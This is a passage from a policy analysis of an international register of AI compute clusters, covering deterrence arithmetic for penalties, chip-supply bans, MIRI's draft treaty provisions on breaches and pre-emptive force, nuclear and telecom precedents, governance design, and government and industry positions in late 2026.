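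Shutting down 100,000 H100s by mistake would cost $4.8 million a day in lost rent, at $2 per chip per hour, and could interrupt services that customers depend on. The law should provide compensation for wrongful orders. Where possible, the authority could slow the links between chips instead of cutting the power, so that customers keep their service.

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a US House bill from July 2026 that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models, though not clusters. An order to shut down a cluster would be easier to check, because an inspector can see that a cluster is off but may not be able to tell whether a company has kept a copy of a model.

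**Prosecution** should be for people who knowingly hide a cluster or lie about its use. Unlike a fine, a prison sentence cannot come out of the company's profits. But the threat of prison could silence employees who took part in the concealment and now want to report it. Competition authorities have dealt with a similar problem by offering immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. A register law could do the same for the first employee who reports a hidden cluster.

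### How large a penalty has to be

A company that weighs the risks coldly will break the rules if it expects to gain more than it loses. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A penalty deters such a company if

p × F > G

where p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the breach. Suppose that a company expects to earn $500 million by training a model on an undeclared cluster and has a 30% chance of being caught. The penalty must then exceed $500 million ÷ 0.3, or about $1.67 billion. A fine of $1 billion sounds severe, but its expected cost is only $300 million, so the company would still come out $200 million ahead on average.

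| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a gain of $500 million |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion |
| 30% | $1.67 billion |
| 60% | $833 million |
| 90% | $556 million |

Doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty needed to deter an operator, so spending money on inspectors and whistleblowers allows smaller fines, which courts are more likely to impose. The penalty needed depends on the operator's chance of paying, which is lower than the detection rate because some cases will fail. If the authority detects 30% of hidden clusters but wins only half of those cases, the operator has a 15% chance of paying, and the penalty has to rise to $3.33 billion.

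The longer a hidden cluster has to run, the more likely the regulator is to find it. If a cluster has a 30% chance of discovery each year and must run for three years to earn the $500 million, its chance of staying hidden is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The chance of detection is therefore 66%, and a penalty of about $760 million is enough to deter the operator. Inspectors are much less likely to find a project that takes three days.

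The calculation assumes that the company keeps its gain even if it is caught. If the authority can confiscate the profits and destroy the model, the additional fine can fall to about $1.17 billion. The company loses the same amount in total, but the authority may find it easier to take the model and its profits than to collect the whole sum in cash.

Many operators could not pay a large fine. A shell company with $50 million in assets can lose only $50 million, however large the fine, so a 30% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $15 million. Making the owner and parent company liable would close most of the gap between the fine and what can be collected. Seizing the hardware has a more limited effect. Ten thousand H100s at $30,000 each are worth $300 million, so a 30% chance of losing them deters only violations that would gain the operator less than $90 million.

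Fines fail to deter operators if the expected gain is large enough. Someone who believes that the first company to build superintelligence will dominate the world economy might value success at $100 billion or far more. Even at $100 billion, with a 30% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $333 billion, which few companies could pay. The authority therefore has to stop such an operator's project instead of relying on fines.

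### Why losing chips may deter more than a fine

An AI company can pay a fine and carry on, but if it cannot buy or rent new chips, it falls behind its competitors. If a competitor's capacity doubled every seven months, a company that started level with it and received no new chips for a year would end the year with less than a third of the competitor's capacity.

Supply sanctions are also easier to apply across borders than fines. The authority may need a court in the country where a company keeps its money to collect a fine, but it needs only the cooperation of a few manufacturers and their distributors to stop a delivery. The regulator would publish a list of barred operators and their parent companies, which sellers would check before shipping and cloud companies would check before renting out a large block of compute. Exporters and data centres already have to investigate some customers'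 ownership under the American rule of November 2026, so the extra check should not cost them much.

Article VI of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft would give the ISIA much of the power it needs. Nobody could sell or transfer AI chips without its authorisation. It would normally approve transfers between parties, but a serious breach would be a good reason to refuse. The draft has no rules on how long a refusal could last or how an operator could appeal. It should have both, because an agency with this power could ruin a company without bringing a case against it.

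Some American politicians already want to use access to chips to pressure other countries. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in March 2026, would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries and entities that lack laws against AI's dangers. This is cruder than a list of barred operators, because careful companies in those countries would lose their supply along with careless ones.

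Supply bans must also meet the deterrence condition. If a company would gain $500 million by not complying and has a 30% chance of being caught, a ban must cost it more than $1.67 billion to deter it. A cloud company that planned to add 100,000 H100s would lose up to $1.75 billion a year in rental income, at $2 per chip per hour. It would lose less in profit because it would not have to buy or power the chips, so a one-year ban might not be enough by itself. A leading AI developer could lose much more, since its customers might move to a competitor with better models and not return.

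A supply ban does nothing about the chips an operator already has. A company that wants only one model could finish it within days and accept the ban. Smuggling and alternative suppliers also weaken the threat. If American suppliers barred a Chinese operator, it could turn to Huawei, and the Chinese government would probably see the ban as another export control. A supply ban works only if the chip-making countries apply the same list of barred operators, which they are more likely to do if the international regulator keeps the list and publishes the reason for each entry.

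### An American bill with much harsher penalties

Some legislators would go as far as banning artificial superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026, and it has not become law. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on milder rules.

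The bill would regulate AI systems rather than clusters. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times MIRI's limit (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is a licensing system, but its penalties could equally apply to a register.

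In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break or try to get around the bans. They compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the state would permanently dissolve them.

Dissolution is a far larger penalty than is needed to deter a valuable company. For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.5% chance of dissolution has an expected cost of $500 million, enough to offset a gain of the same size from not complying. But a prosecutor would hesitate to dissolve a company that millions of people use, and the threat has little effect if nobody expects the government to carry it out. A shell company with no assets also loses nothing by being dissolved. The prison term is more useful against shell companies because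 it applies to the people who set them up.

The summary gives the new department the job of monitoring frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could hardly do either without entering data centres, but the summary does not mention inspections or search warrants, so a register law would need to spell these out. Under the 1998 American act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a site. Congress set the civil penalty for blocking them at up to $25,000 a day. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can earn $480,000 a day at $2 an hour per chip, so its owner could easily afford that penalty.

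Critics of the bill object mainly to its definition of the crime. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait, such as the ability to automate AI research. The bill's sponsors say today's models can already do this, which would mean the bill outlaws existing products. The criminal penalties also cover people who recklessly ignored a known risk, even if they did not intend to break the law.

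This is a serious objection to the bill but a weaker one to penalties for not registering, because an operator can count its chips, while engineers may honestly disagree about whether a model can automate research. A recklessness standard might suit a register, because it would cover an executive who suspected that a site was above the threshold and avoided asking. It would be too harsh for errors in less clear-cut entries, such as a forecast of how much training a cluster will do.

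### When a state is in breach

Under Article XI of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft, a government that suspects another can send it a complaint, for example about a large building with its own substation and no entry in the register. It also informs the ISIA's Director-General and executive council. After receiving the complaint, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain the building.

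If the explanation is not convincing, the complaining government can ask the council to step in. The council can share what it knows, have the ISIA's staff collect more documents, hold closed technical meetings and recommend a solution. The complaining government can also request a challenge inspection.

If the council finds a violation, its main options are to require more monitoring or new restrictions on the state's AI activities, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the "Protective Actions" in Article XII. The hardware penalty fits the violation. A state that hid 10,000 H100s might have to surrender those chips and perhaps 10,000 more, which would reduce both its gain and its ability to try again. Sanctions are weaker than they sound because the council can only "call for" them, and each government decides whether to join.

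A finding needs only a majority of the council, so it could go against the United States or China. In the version by Scher and colleagues, each of those two countries has a veto, so a finding against either would require its own consent. They could still pursue the dispute directly, as the two sides did under nuclear arms treaties, but a formal finding would be useful mainly against other countries.

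Article XI of the website version sets no deadline for the council's decision and does not stop an accused state with a seat from voting. Both rules would be easy to add. The draft also has no penalty between extra monitoring and the loss of hardware. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members suspend a state's rights, and in 2021 they took away Syria's vote after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. Losing a vote would not stop a secret AI project, but it would be a proportionate penalty for a government that repeatedly failed to file.

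Money matters less than power to governments in these disputes. Roll Call quotes President Trump telling the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A leader who believes this will not give up a secret project to avoid losing a few billion dollars in trade. The council could make a secret project less attractive by finding it and taking its chips before it succeeds.

### Sabotage and force as a last resort

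Article XII would allow a state to act against another country's AI project if the state has credible evidence that the project aims to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The permitted actions include cyberattacks, seizing clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

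When it acts, or as soon as security permits, the state must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other parties agree not to retaliate. No state needs the executive council's permission to act, but the council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a state that acted without good reason.

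Failing to register a cluster would not be enough to justify an attack, which would require evidence of work aimed at superintelligence. Under Article II, the treaty presumes that aim only when someone breaks the training limits without authorisation. In practice, though, a frightened government may treat the existence of a hidden cluster as proof of forbidden training, because nobody outside can see what the cluster is computing.

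Lawyers would object that the UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run that might lead to a dangerous system months later is hard to describe as an imminent attack. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, so the parties could not agree to set it aside. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor, even though Israel said it was preventing a future nuclear attack.

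The danger of escalation is at least as serious. The countries with the largest clusters include nuclear powers, and a government whose data centres have been attacked may retaliate even if it promised not to. The attacker could also be acting on bad intelligence, as the United States and its allies were when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Even the possibility of a strike would give states a reason to put their clusters underground or on military bases, where inspectors could less easily reach them.

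MIRI's reply is based on the size of the threat. Article XII argues that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because of the scale and speed of the danger. A note in the website draft compares the creation of a single superintelligence outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far above the risks that governments accept elsewhere, for example in the nuclear industry. They acknowledge that their plan has costs and dangers, but consider an unchecked race to superintelligence worse. Their enforcement plan begins with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt AI projects only "if needed".

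If a strike were the only way to prevent a one-in-ten chance of extinction, few people would give much weight to the Charter, but the argument includes no way for a government to know that it faced such a case. A cluster's absence from the register is weak evidence, and stronger evidence would usually come from a spy agency that cannot make it public. The council could be required to approve strikes in advance, except when a forbidden run is already under way. The attacker would then at least have to convince other governments first, but the accused state would also have time to hide the evidence, which is presumably why MIRI left the decision to individual states.

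### What nuclear referrals have achieved

When the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The main states it has reported are North Korea, Iran and Syria.

| State | Board's finding | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993, and again in February 2003 | An appeal in May 1993, broad sanctions in October 2006 |
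| Iran | September 2005, with referral in February 2006 | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | June 2011 | No resolution |

In 1993 the Security Council asked North Korea to admit inspectors and remain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but imposed no sanctions. Direct talks with the United States achieved more, and in 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. After that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported the country to the Security Council again the next month. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

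MIRI's draft treaty would be harder to leave than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three, and hand over or disable its covered clusters before leaving. North Korea's example suggests that a government determined to leave would ignore both conditions, but it would at least have openly broken the treaty rather than left legally.

Iran's case moved faster. Sanctions came 15 months after the finding and grew tighter until 2010. They did not stop the programme, which expanded from a few hundred uranium-enriching centrifuges to about 19,000. But they hurt Iran's economy and helped bring about the 2015 deal, almost ten years after the finding, under which Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. The finding gave other governments a shared legal basis for pressure that the United States could not have applied alone.

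The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach again on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had been preparing for months, so the finding probably did not cause the attack, though it made the attack easier to justify. Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. A strike on a secret computing cluster could likewise destroy the chips in one building but end the inspections that would have found other secret clusters.

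Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, almost four years before the board's finding. Russia and China opposed action in the Security Council, and the referral led to nothing.

Delays like those in nuclear enforcement would be much more damaging in AI. In the 15 months between the finding that Iran was not complying and the first UN sanctions, 10,000 H100s could complete about 150 training runs of the size that MIRI would forbid. A state friendly with a permanent member of the Security Council might never face sanctions.

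The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a partial solution, known as snapback. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. A veto therefore could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

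If the regulator's executive council found that a country had seriously breached the registration rules, deliveries of new AI chips to that country could stop after a fixed period unless the council voted to continue them. This could work well against a country that imports its chips, but it would have the least effect on the United States and China, which can design their own.

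## What would make states accept the register

A supply ban would do little to the United States or China, so neither is likely to register its clusters unless it sees an advantage in doing so. Other governments have less power to refuse, but if they resented the register, they would file late and careless entries.

### Three meanings of recognition

States could recognise a register in three ways, and could accept one without the others. Suppose that Norway registers a cluster of 50,000 H100s.

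**Legal authority** means Norway has accepted the regulator's power to demand the filing. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and most of them would also need a domestic law. In the United States, ratifying a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, although presidents often make less formal agreements without that vote.

The UN Security Council offers a faster route, since it can bind every UN member. In 2004 its resolution 1540 obliged all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and called on them to report on those laws within six months. A similar resolution could require governments to register clusters even if they had signed no treaty. But any of the five permanent members could veto it, and governments that had no say in the rule might file as little as possible.

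**Mutual recognition** means that other states treat Norway's entry as true without checking it again. An American exporter could then ship chips to the site based on that entry.

Registering gives the operator **rights**. In both versions of MIRI's draft treaty, only parties may own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Scher and colleagues count the ability to have chips "without a protective response from other states" as a reason to join. Part of the reason to register under their plan is therefore protection against sanctions, seizure and attack. A register without such a ban would have to offer operators something else.

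### A register that gives its users rights

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, keeps the Master International Frequency Register. A government notifies the ITU of the frequency that a station or satellite will use, and the ITU checks the notice against its rules. If the notice passes, the government gains a right to international recognition of that use, so other governments must take it into account when they assign frequencies and avoid causing it harmful interference.

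The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) cannot fine anyone, but governments register their satellites with it because an unregistered satellite has a much weaker claim to protection from interference. They also have a reason to register accurately, since an entry for the wrong frequency does not protect the frequency the satellite uses.

A satellite entry lapses if the government does not bring it into use within seven years. For a fixed position above the equator, bringing the entry into use means keeping a working satellite there for 90 days. The deadline exists because governments can file for satellites that nobody has built. Tonga claimed 16 orbital positions in the late 1980s and later leased some of those it kept. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 327,000 satellites. Operators of large constellations must now also launch 10%, 50% and finally all of their satellites by later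 deadlines.

A cluster register could apply the lapse rule to planned sites. Seven years would be far too long for a data centre, but a notice could expire if the operator had not switched the cluster on within two years. The rule would matter most if the number of chips were limited and an early entry helped a company claim a share.

The right that comes with registering a satellite frequency is harder to copy for clusters. Two satellites on the same frequency can ruin each other's signals, so each owner benefits when the other consults the register. Clusters don't interfere with each other, so states would have to create the benefits of registration by agreement, for example by approving chip deliveries to registered sites automatically and letting only registered clusters sell computing to customers in other member countries. Both benefits would appeal to a cloud company but offer little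 to a ministry running a secret project with chips it already has.

### Why ship registers attract lax governments

Ships also need an entry in a national register, but the owner can usually choose the country. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies, but does not define the term. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which own few ships, together register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage. Not all of their standards are low, but the operators of a register funded by fees have a reason not to displease shipowners.

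A data centre can't move to another country's register as quickly as a ship can, but its owner can choose where to build it. Suppose a country has cheap electricity and a national authority of two people who approve whatever an operator sends them. The country gains investment and tax revenue from the data centres built there, while the risks fall mostly on everyone else. Mutual recognition makes this problem worse if it requires all the other parties to accept the country's entries, because they then have to rely on its careless checks.

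Shipping has a partial remedy for countries that register unsafe ships. Since 1982, a group of European and other maritime authorities has coordinated inspections of foreign ships in its ports. Inspectors can detain unsafe ships, and they check ships more often if they are registered in countries with poor records. A computing cluster never enters a foreign port, but it needs foreign chips and often foreign customers. Governments that distrusted the country that registered it could block chip sales to the cluster and bar their own customers from using it.

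### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than firms or AI projects, for meeting international oversight standards. Other states could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

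For a cluster register, the organisation would test the national authority. Auditors might pick 50 large data centres from satellite images and sales records, then check how many were on the country's list and how many entries were accurate. They would also check whether the authority had ever inspected or fined anyone. If the country passed, other parties would accept its entries and allow chip deliveries to its operators. If it failed, they would check each entry themselves or suspend deliveries until the country improved.

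This would spare the international regulator much of the work, since it would audit perhaps a hundred governments closely and only a sample of the thousands of small clusters. Companies would also have a reason to press their own government to do the job properly, because they would lose customers if the government did not.

The same feature is unfair to careful companies in badly run countries. An operator with a perfect entry would lose access to chips because its government had failed an audit. The regulator could soften this by inspecting individual sites in uncertified countries at the operator's expense.

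The import ban is the weakest part of the scheme for this purpose. Companies now use AI to design products, write software and answer customers, so a ban on goods whose supply chains include AI could cover nearly everything, and a customs officer inspecting car parts cannot tell which cluster helped design them. A ban on buying computing or AI services directly from uncertified countries would be narrower and much easier to check. Even that might conflict with trade agreements unless governments relied on the agreements' national security exceptions.

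Certification has worked reasonably well against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force has about 40 members and no treaty, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Many governments have changed their laws to get off the lists. However, this pressure works best on countries that depend on foreign banks. An organisation that refused to certify the United States or China would hurt its other members at least as much as the country it refused.

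### Who would govern it

MIRI's two versions differ greatly on who decides. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, all parties meet at least once a year, with one vote each. They set overall policy, adopt the budget and elect ten of the executive council's 15 members by region. Parties share the costs on a scale derived from the UN's, under which the United States pays 22% and China about 20%.

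Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the two-member council sets policy and its members cover the costs. They can invite other parties to the council's discussions and may later admit them as members. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can adapt faster, and that powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests.

The website version is fairer, but the two largest owners of compute, the United States and China, would have only two of the 15 votes. Eight countries with hardly any large clusters could order new restrictions on both. The version by Scher and colleagues protects the two powers so well that every other country has to trust them. Different decisions could use different designs. A council of 15 could run a register that only collects information, because the council would then have little power to hurt anyone. Shutting down clusters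 could require American and Chinese consent.

A further choice is whether to place the register in the UN or start with a small coalition.

| | UN body | Small coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Potentially all 193 UN members | Countries with large clusters or essential chip factories |
| Speed | Slow, with many governments to satisfy | Possibly months, if the members agree |
| Main strength | Few countries could call it a rival's project | Members control most of the chips |
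| Main weakness | The General Assembly cannot compel states to file | Outsiders did not write the rules |

The UN already has bodies that could discuss the register. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the UN was unlikely to change anything materially in the short run. The next chance to review the bodies and give them more power is in 2027 or 2028.

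A coalition could start the register sooner than a UN body could, then hand it over later. Nuclear governance also developed in stages. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its present inspection work. The coalition should publish its definitions and filing rules from the start, so that later members can join without renegotiating everything.

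### Military and classified clusters

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to keep a cluster off the register, and the means to build one that outsiders would fear. Existing rules often leave them out. Members of the International Telecommunication Union remain free to run military radio installations as they choose, though they should avoid harmful interference as far as possible. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, with the EU's AI Act as the clearest case. Separate rules may cover the exempted systems, but governments often do not publish them, so their "absence from the public record cannot be distinguished from non-existence", according to the study.

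A full exemption for military and classified sites would defeat an arms-control register, because a government could avoid declaring a company's training project by moving it to a military base or classifying the data centre.

MIRI's draft requires military clusters to register but lets inspectors treat them differently. In the version by Scher and colleagues, sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security for those who do enter. They admit that treating clusters differently could damage the agreement if parties saw it as unfair.

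Arms-control treaties offer compromises between inspection and secrecy. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile factories, but not enter the factories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers before an inspection, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns another way. At a military data centre, inspectors could count the chips, measure power use and confirm that the network links were too slow for large training runs, without learning what the programs did.

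States could also allow each country a small amount of military compute that inspectors would not examine closely. How much they should allow depends on the register's purpose. A government that pooled 10,000 exempt H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in three days, but it would need about four years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known in late 2025. That allowance would be tolerable in a register meant to show who can train a frontier model, but it would make the register useless for enforcing MIRI's ban.

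### Abuse of the regulator's power

The countries on the council could use a cluster regulator against their rivals. They might delay a rival's chip deliveries, order frequent inspections of its best laboratory, or declare its register entries incomplete when trade negotiations went badly.

Scher and colleagues' list of verification methods includes hardware that would let the executive council switch chips off remotely if it could not verify compliance. This power would particularly worry buyers of chips. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each veto a shutdown of their own chips, but India or Brazil could not. Governments already take the risk of remote shutdown seriously. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over suspicions that its H20 chips contained features for tracking and remote shutdown, which the company denied.

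Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised data centres, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because a race to superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That is an argument for accepting some risk of abuse, but it doesn't give a country a way to challenge a particular order. They suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards, but their draft has no independent body to hear appeals.

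The Radio Regulations Board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose 12 part-time members come from different regions, reviews decisions by the office that maintains the frequency register. A cluster register could have a similar panel, with the power to restore a cancelled entry and a deadline of perhaps 30 days to decide. A register without a ban would also give officials less power to abuse, since keeping a list of data centres doesn't require tracking researchers or switching off chips.

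Some treaty proposals assume that each country will have a regulator independent of its government, which is unrealistic in one-party states such as China. It would be more practical to require that the regulator be technically competent and to let outsiders verify its results, as the IAEA does when it inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside the national authorities.

### Fairness to states with little compute

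MIRI expects smaller countries to hesitate most to join, because monitoring costs are large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity of their own. Under MIRI's threshold, a country with one university cluster of 24 H100s would need a law, a national authority and a filing every 90 days. The United States would need the same system but could spread its cost over millions of chips. MIRI proposes that richer parties share the costs and provide technical help, and that members get access to the coalition's clusters for socially useful work.

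A higher registration threshold would remove much of the burden. If it were set at 10,000 H100-equivalents, most poor countries would only have to file a short annual statement that they have no clusters to register.

Even with cost-sharing, states could still complain that the rules protect those who already have chips. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council could limit the world's annual chip production to replacements and modest growth for approved uses. This would roughly preserve the present distribution, in which five American companies hold 71% of AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Many governments have made a similar complaint for decades about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons.

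Rich countries filed first for the best satellite positions, so the members of the ITU, the international radio regulator, reserved some capacity for every country, including those with no satellites. A compute treaty could reserve a stated share of the world's chips in the same way. One per cent of the world's 32 million H100-equivalents would give a hundred countries 3,200 each. A country could complete a forbidden training run in nine days with that many, so MIRI would want the chips kept in monitored data centres. But a finance ministry would value a fixed number of chips more than a general promise of access.

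### Can a coalition manage without everyone else?

MIRI claims that not every state needs to join if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Its argument depends on the supply chain being concentrated in NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, and in the two South Korean firms and one American firm that dominate the memory market. A coalition of China and these suppliers' home countries could stop outsiders from buying new chips, and the chips they already had would gradually fail or become obsolete.

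The argument fails without China, which makes some of its own chips and is trying to replace the rest of the supply chain. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all of that compute stayed outside the register, the coalition would be registering its own clusters while its main rival did not.

Even with China in the coalition, the number of chips left outside matters, not the coalition's percentage. The table assumes a world stock of 32 million H100-equivalents. It also assumes that outsiders could connect all their chips for one run at 40% of peak speed, which is generous to them.

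| Share outside the coalition | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 million | 13 minutes | 5 days |
| 1% | 320,000 | 2 hours | 46 days |
| 0.1% | 32,000 | 22 hours | 15 months |
| 0.01% | 3,200 | 9 days | 12 years |

A coalition with 99.9% of the world's chips could keep outsiders from quickly matching the largest training runs of 2025, but it could not stop them from passing the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft within a day. If danger begins at that limit, either nearly every country must join or the coalition must find and stop almost every project outside it. MIRI plans for both, and says that countries with very large numbers of chips must be members.

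Better algorithms are a more serious problem for the argument than leftover hardware. Suppose outsiders lose a fifth of their chips each year, while the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. The outsiders' remaining chips could then achieve about 2.4 times as much each year as the year before. MIRI's proposed research ban should slow this, but it would bind only the parties and their citizens, and a few researchers who moved abroad could take valuable knowledge with them. MIRI replies that a state with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage, which is plausible but untested.

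Companies in non-member countries could also rent computing power that they cannot buy. Both versions of MIRI's draft would let them use members' clusters remotely, under monitoring. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as a further step. Allowing rentals would be better for a register, because the regulator can see customers on a registered cluster, while customers forced off it have a reason to buy smuggled chips.

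The coalition would have to watch every country that stayed out, and a member could secretly move a project to one of them. Firms in non-member countries could undercut firms that pay for compliance, and would lobby their own governments not to join. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-members to remove that advantage. But a country that joined only to avoid a trade ban might enforce the rules badly. Certification would be one way to detect this.

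Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that a halt by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. A register alone has much better prospects, because the regulator only aims to see most of the compute. The United States could require American companies to register their clusters wherever they are. If the register covered the five largest American owners and China, the two governments could account for about 80% of the world's AI compute before any other country joined.

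### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

Governments and AI companies called for international rules several times in the autumn of 2026, but none of the calls, as reported, included a request for a register of clusters.

On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, warning that its development could outpace people's ability to control it. The summary in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) mentions no particular way to enforce them.

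Two days later, France convened a meeting of the Security Council at which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. He and Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted to prevent any one company or country from controlling AI's power. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when his country leads the G20 in 2027.

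The American response mattered most for a register. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". An international regulator with a list of American data centres would presumably count as one. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to rival technology blocs and said that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. Beijing would probably object to a small coalition led by Washington on the same grounds.

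*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a fuller plan published that month, proposes slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea of pacing but did not help work out the details.

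The evaluators inside companies and an external register of hardware could each find things the other would miss. An evaluator at Anthropic might notice an unreported training run, but could not discover a cluster belonging to a company that had never let evaluators in. Amodei acknowledges that verifying authoritarian governments' compliance would be hard, and a shared list of clusters would be one place to start.

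Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), did not take up the idea. It bases possible legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei supports working with China on safety but wants to keep American export controls. China might reasonably ask why it should list its chips for a country that is trying to limit their number.

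The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. Amodei writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. In early December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These commitments concern companies' internal controls and do not require them to give anyone a list of their clusters.

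The talks between the United States and China come closest to the kind of agreement a register would need, because they involve the two governments that would have to exchange the data. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the mistrust, fierce competition and accusations of AI theft surrounding the start of the talks, but also experts who saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. The two governments then agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of them. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had started, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

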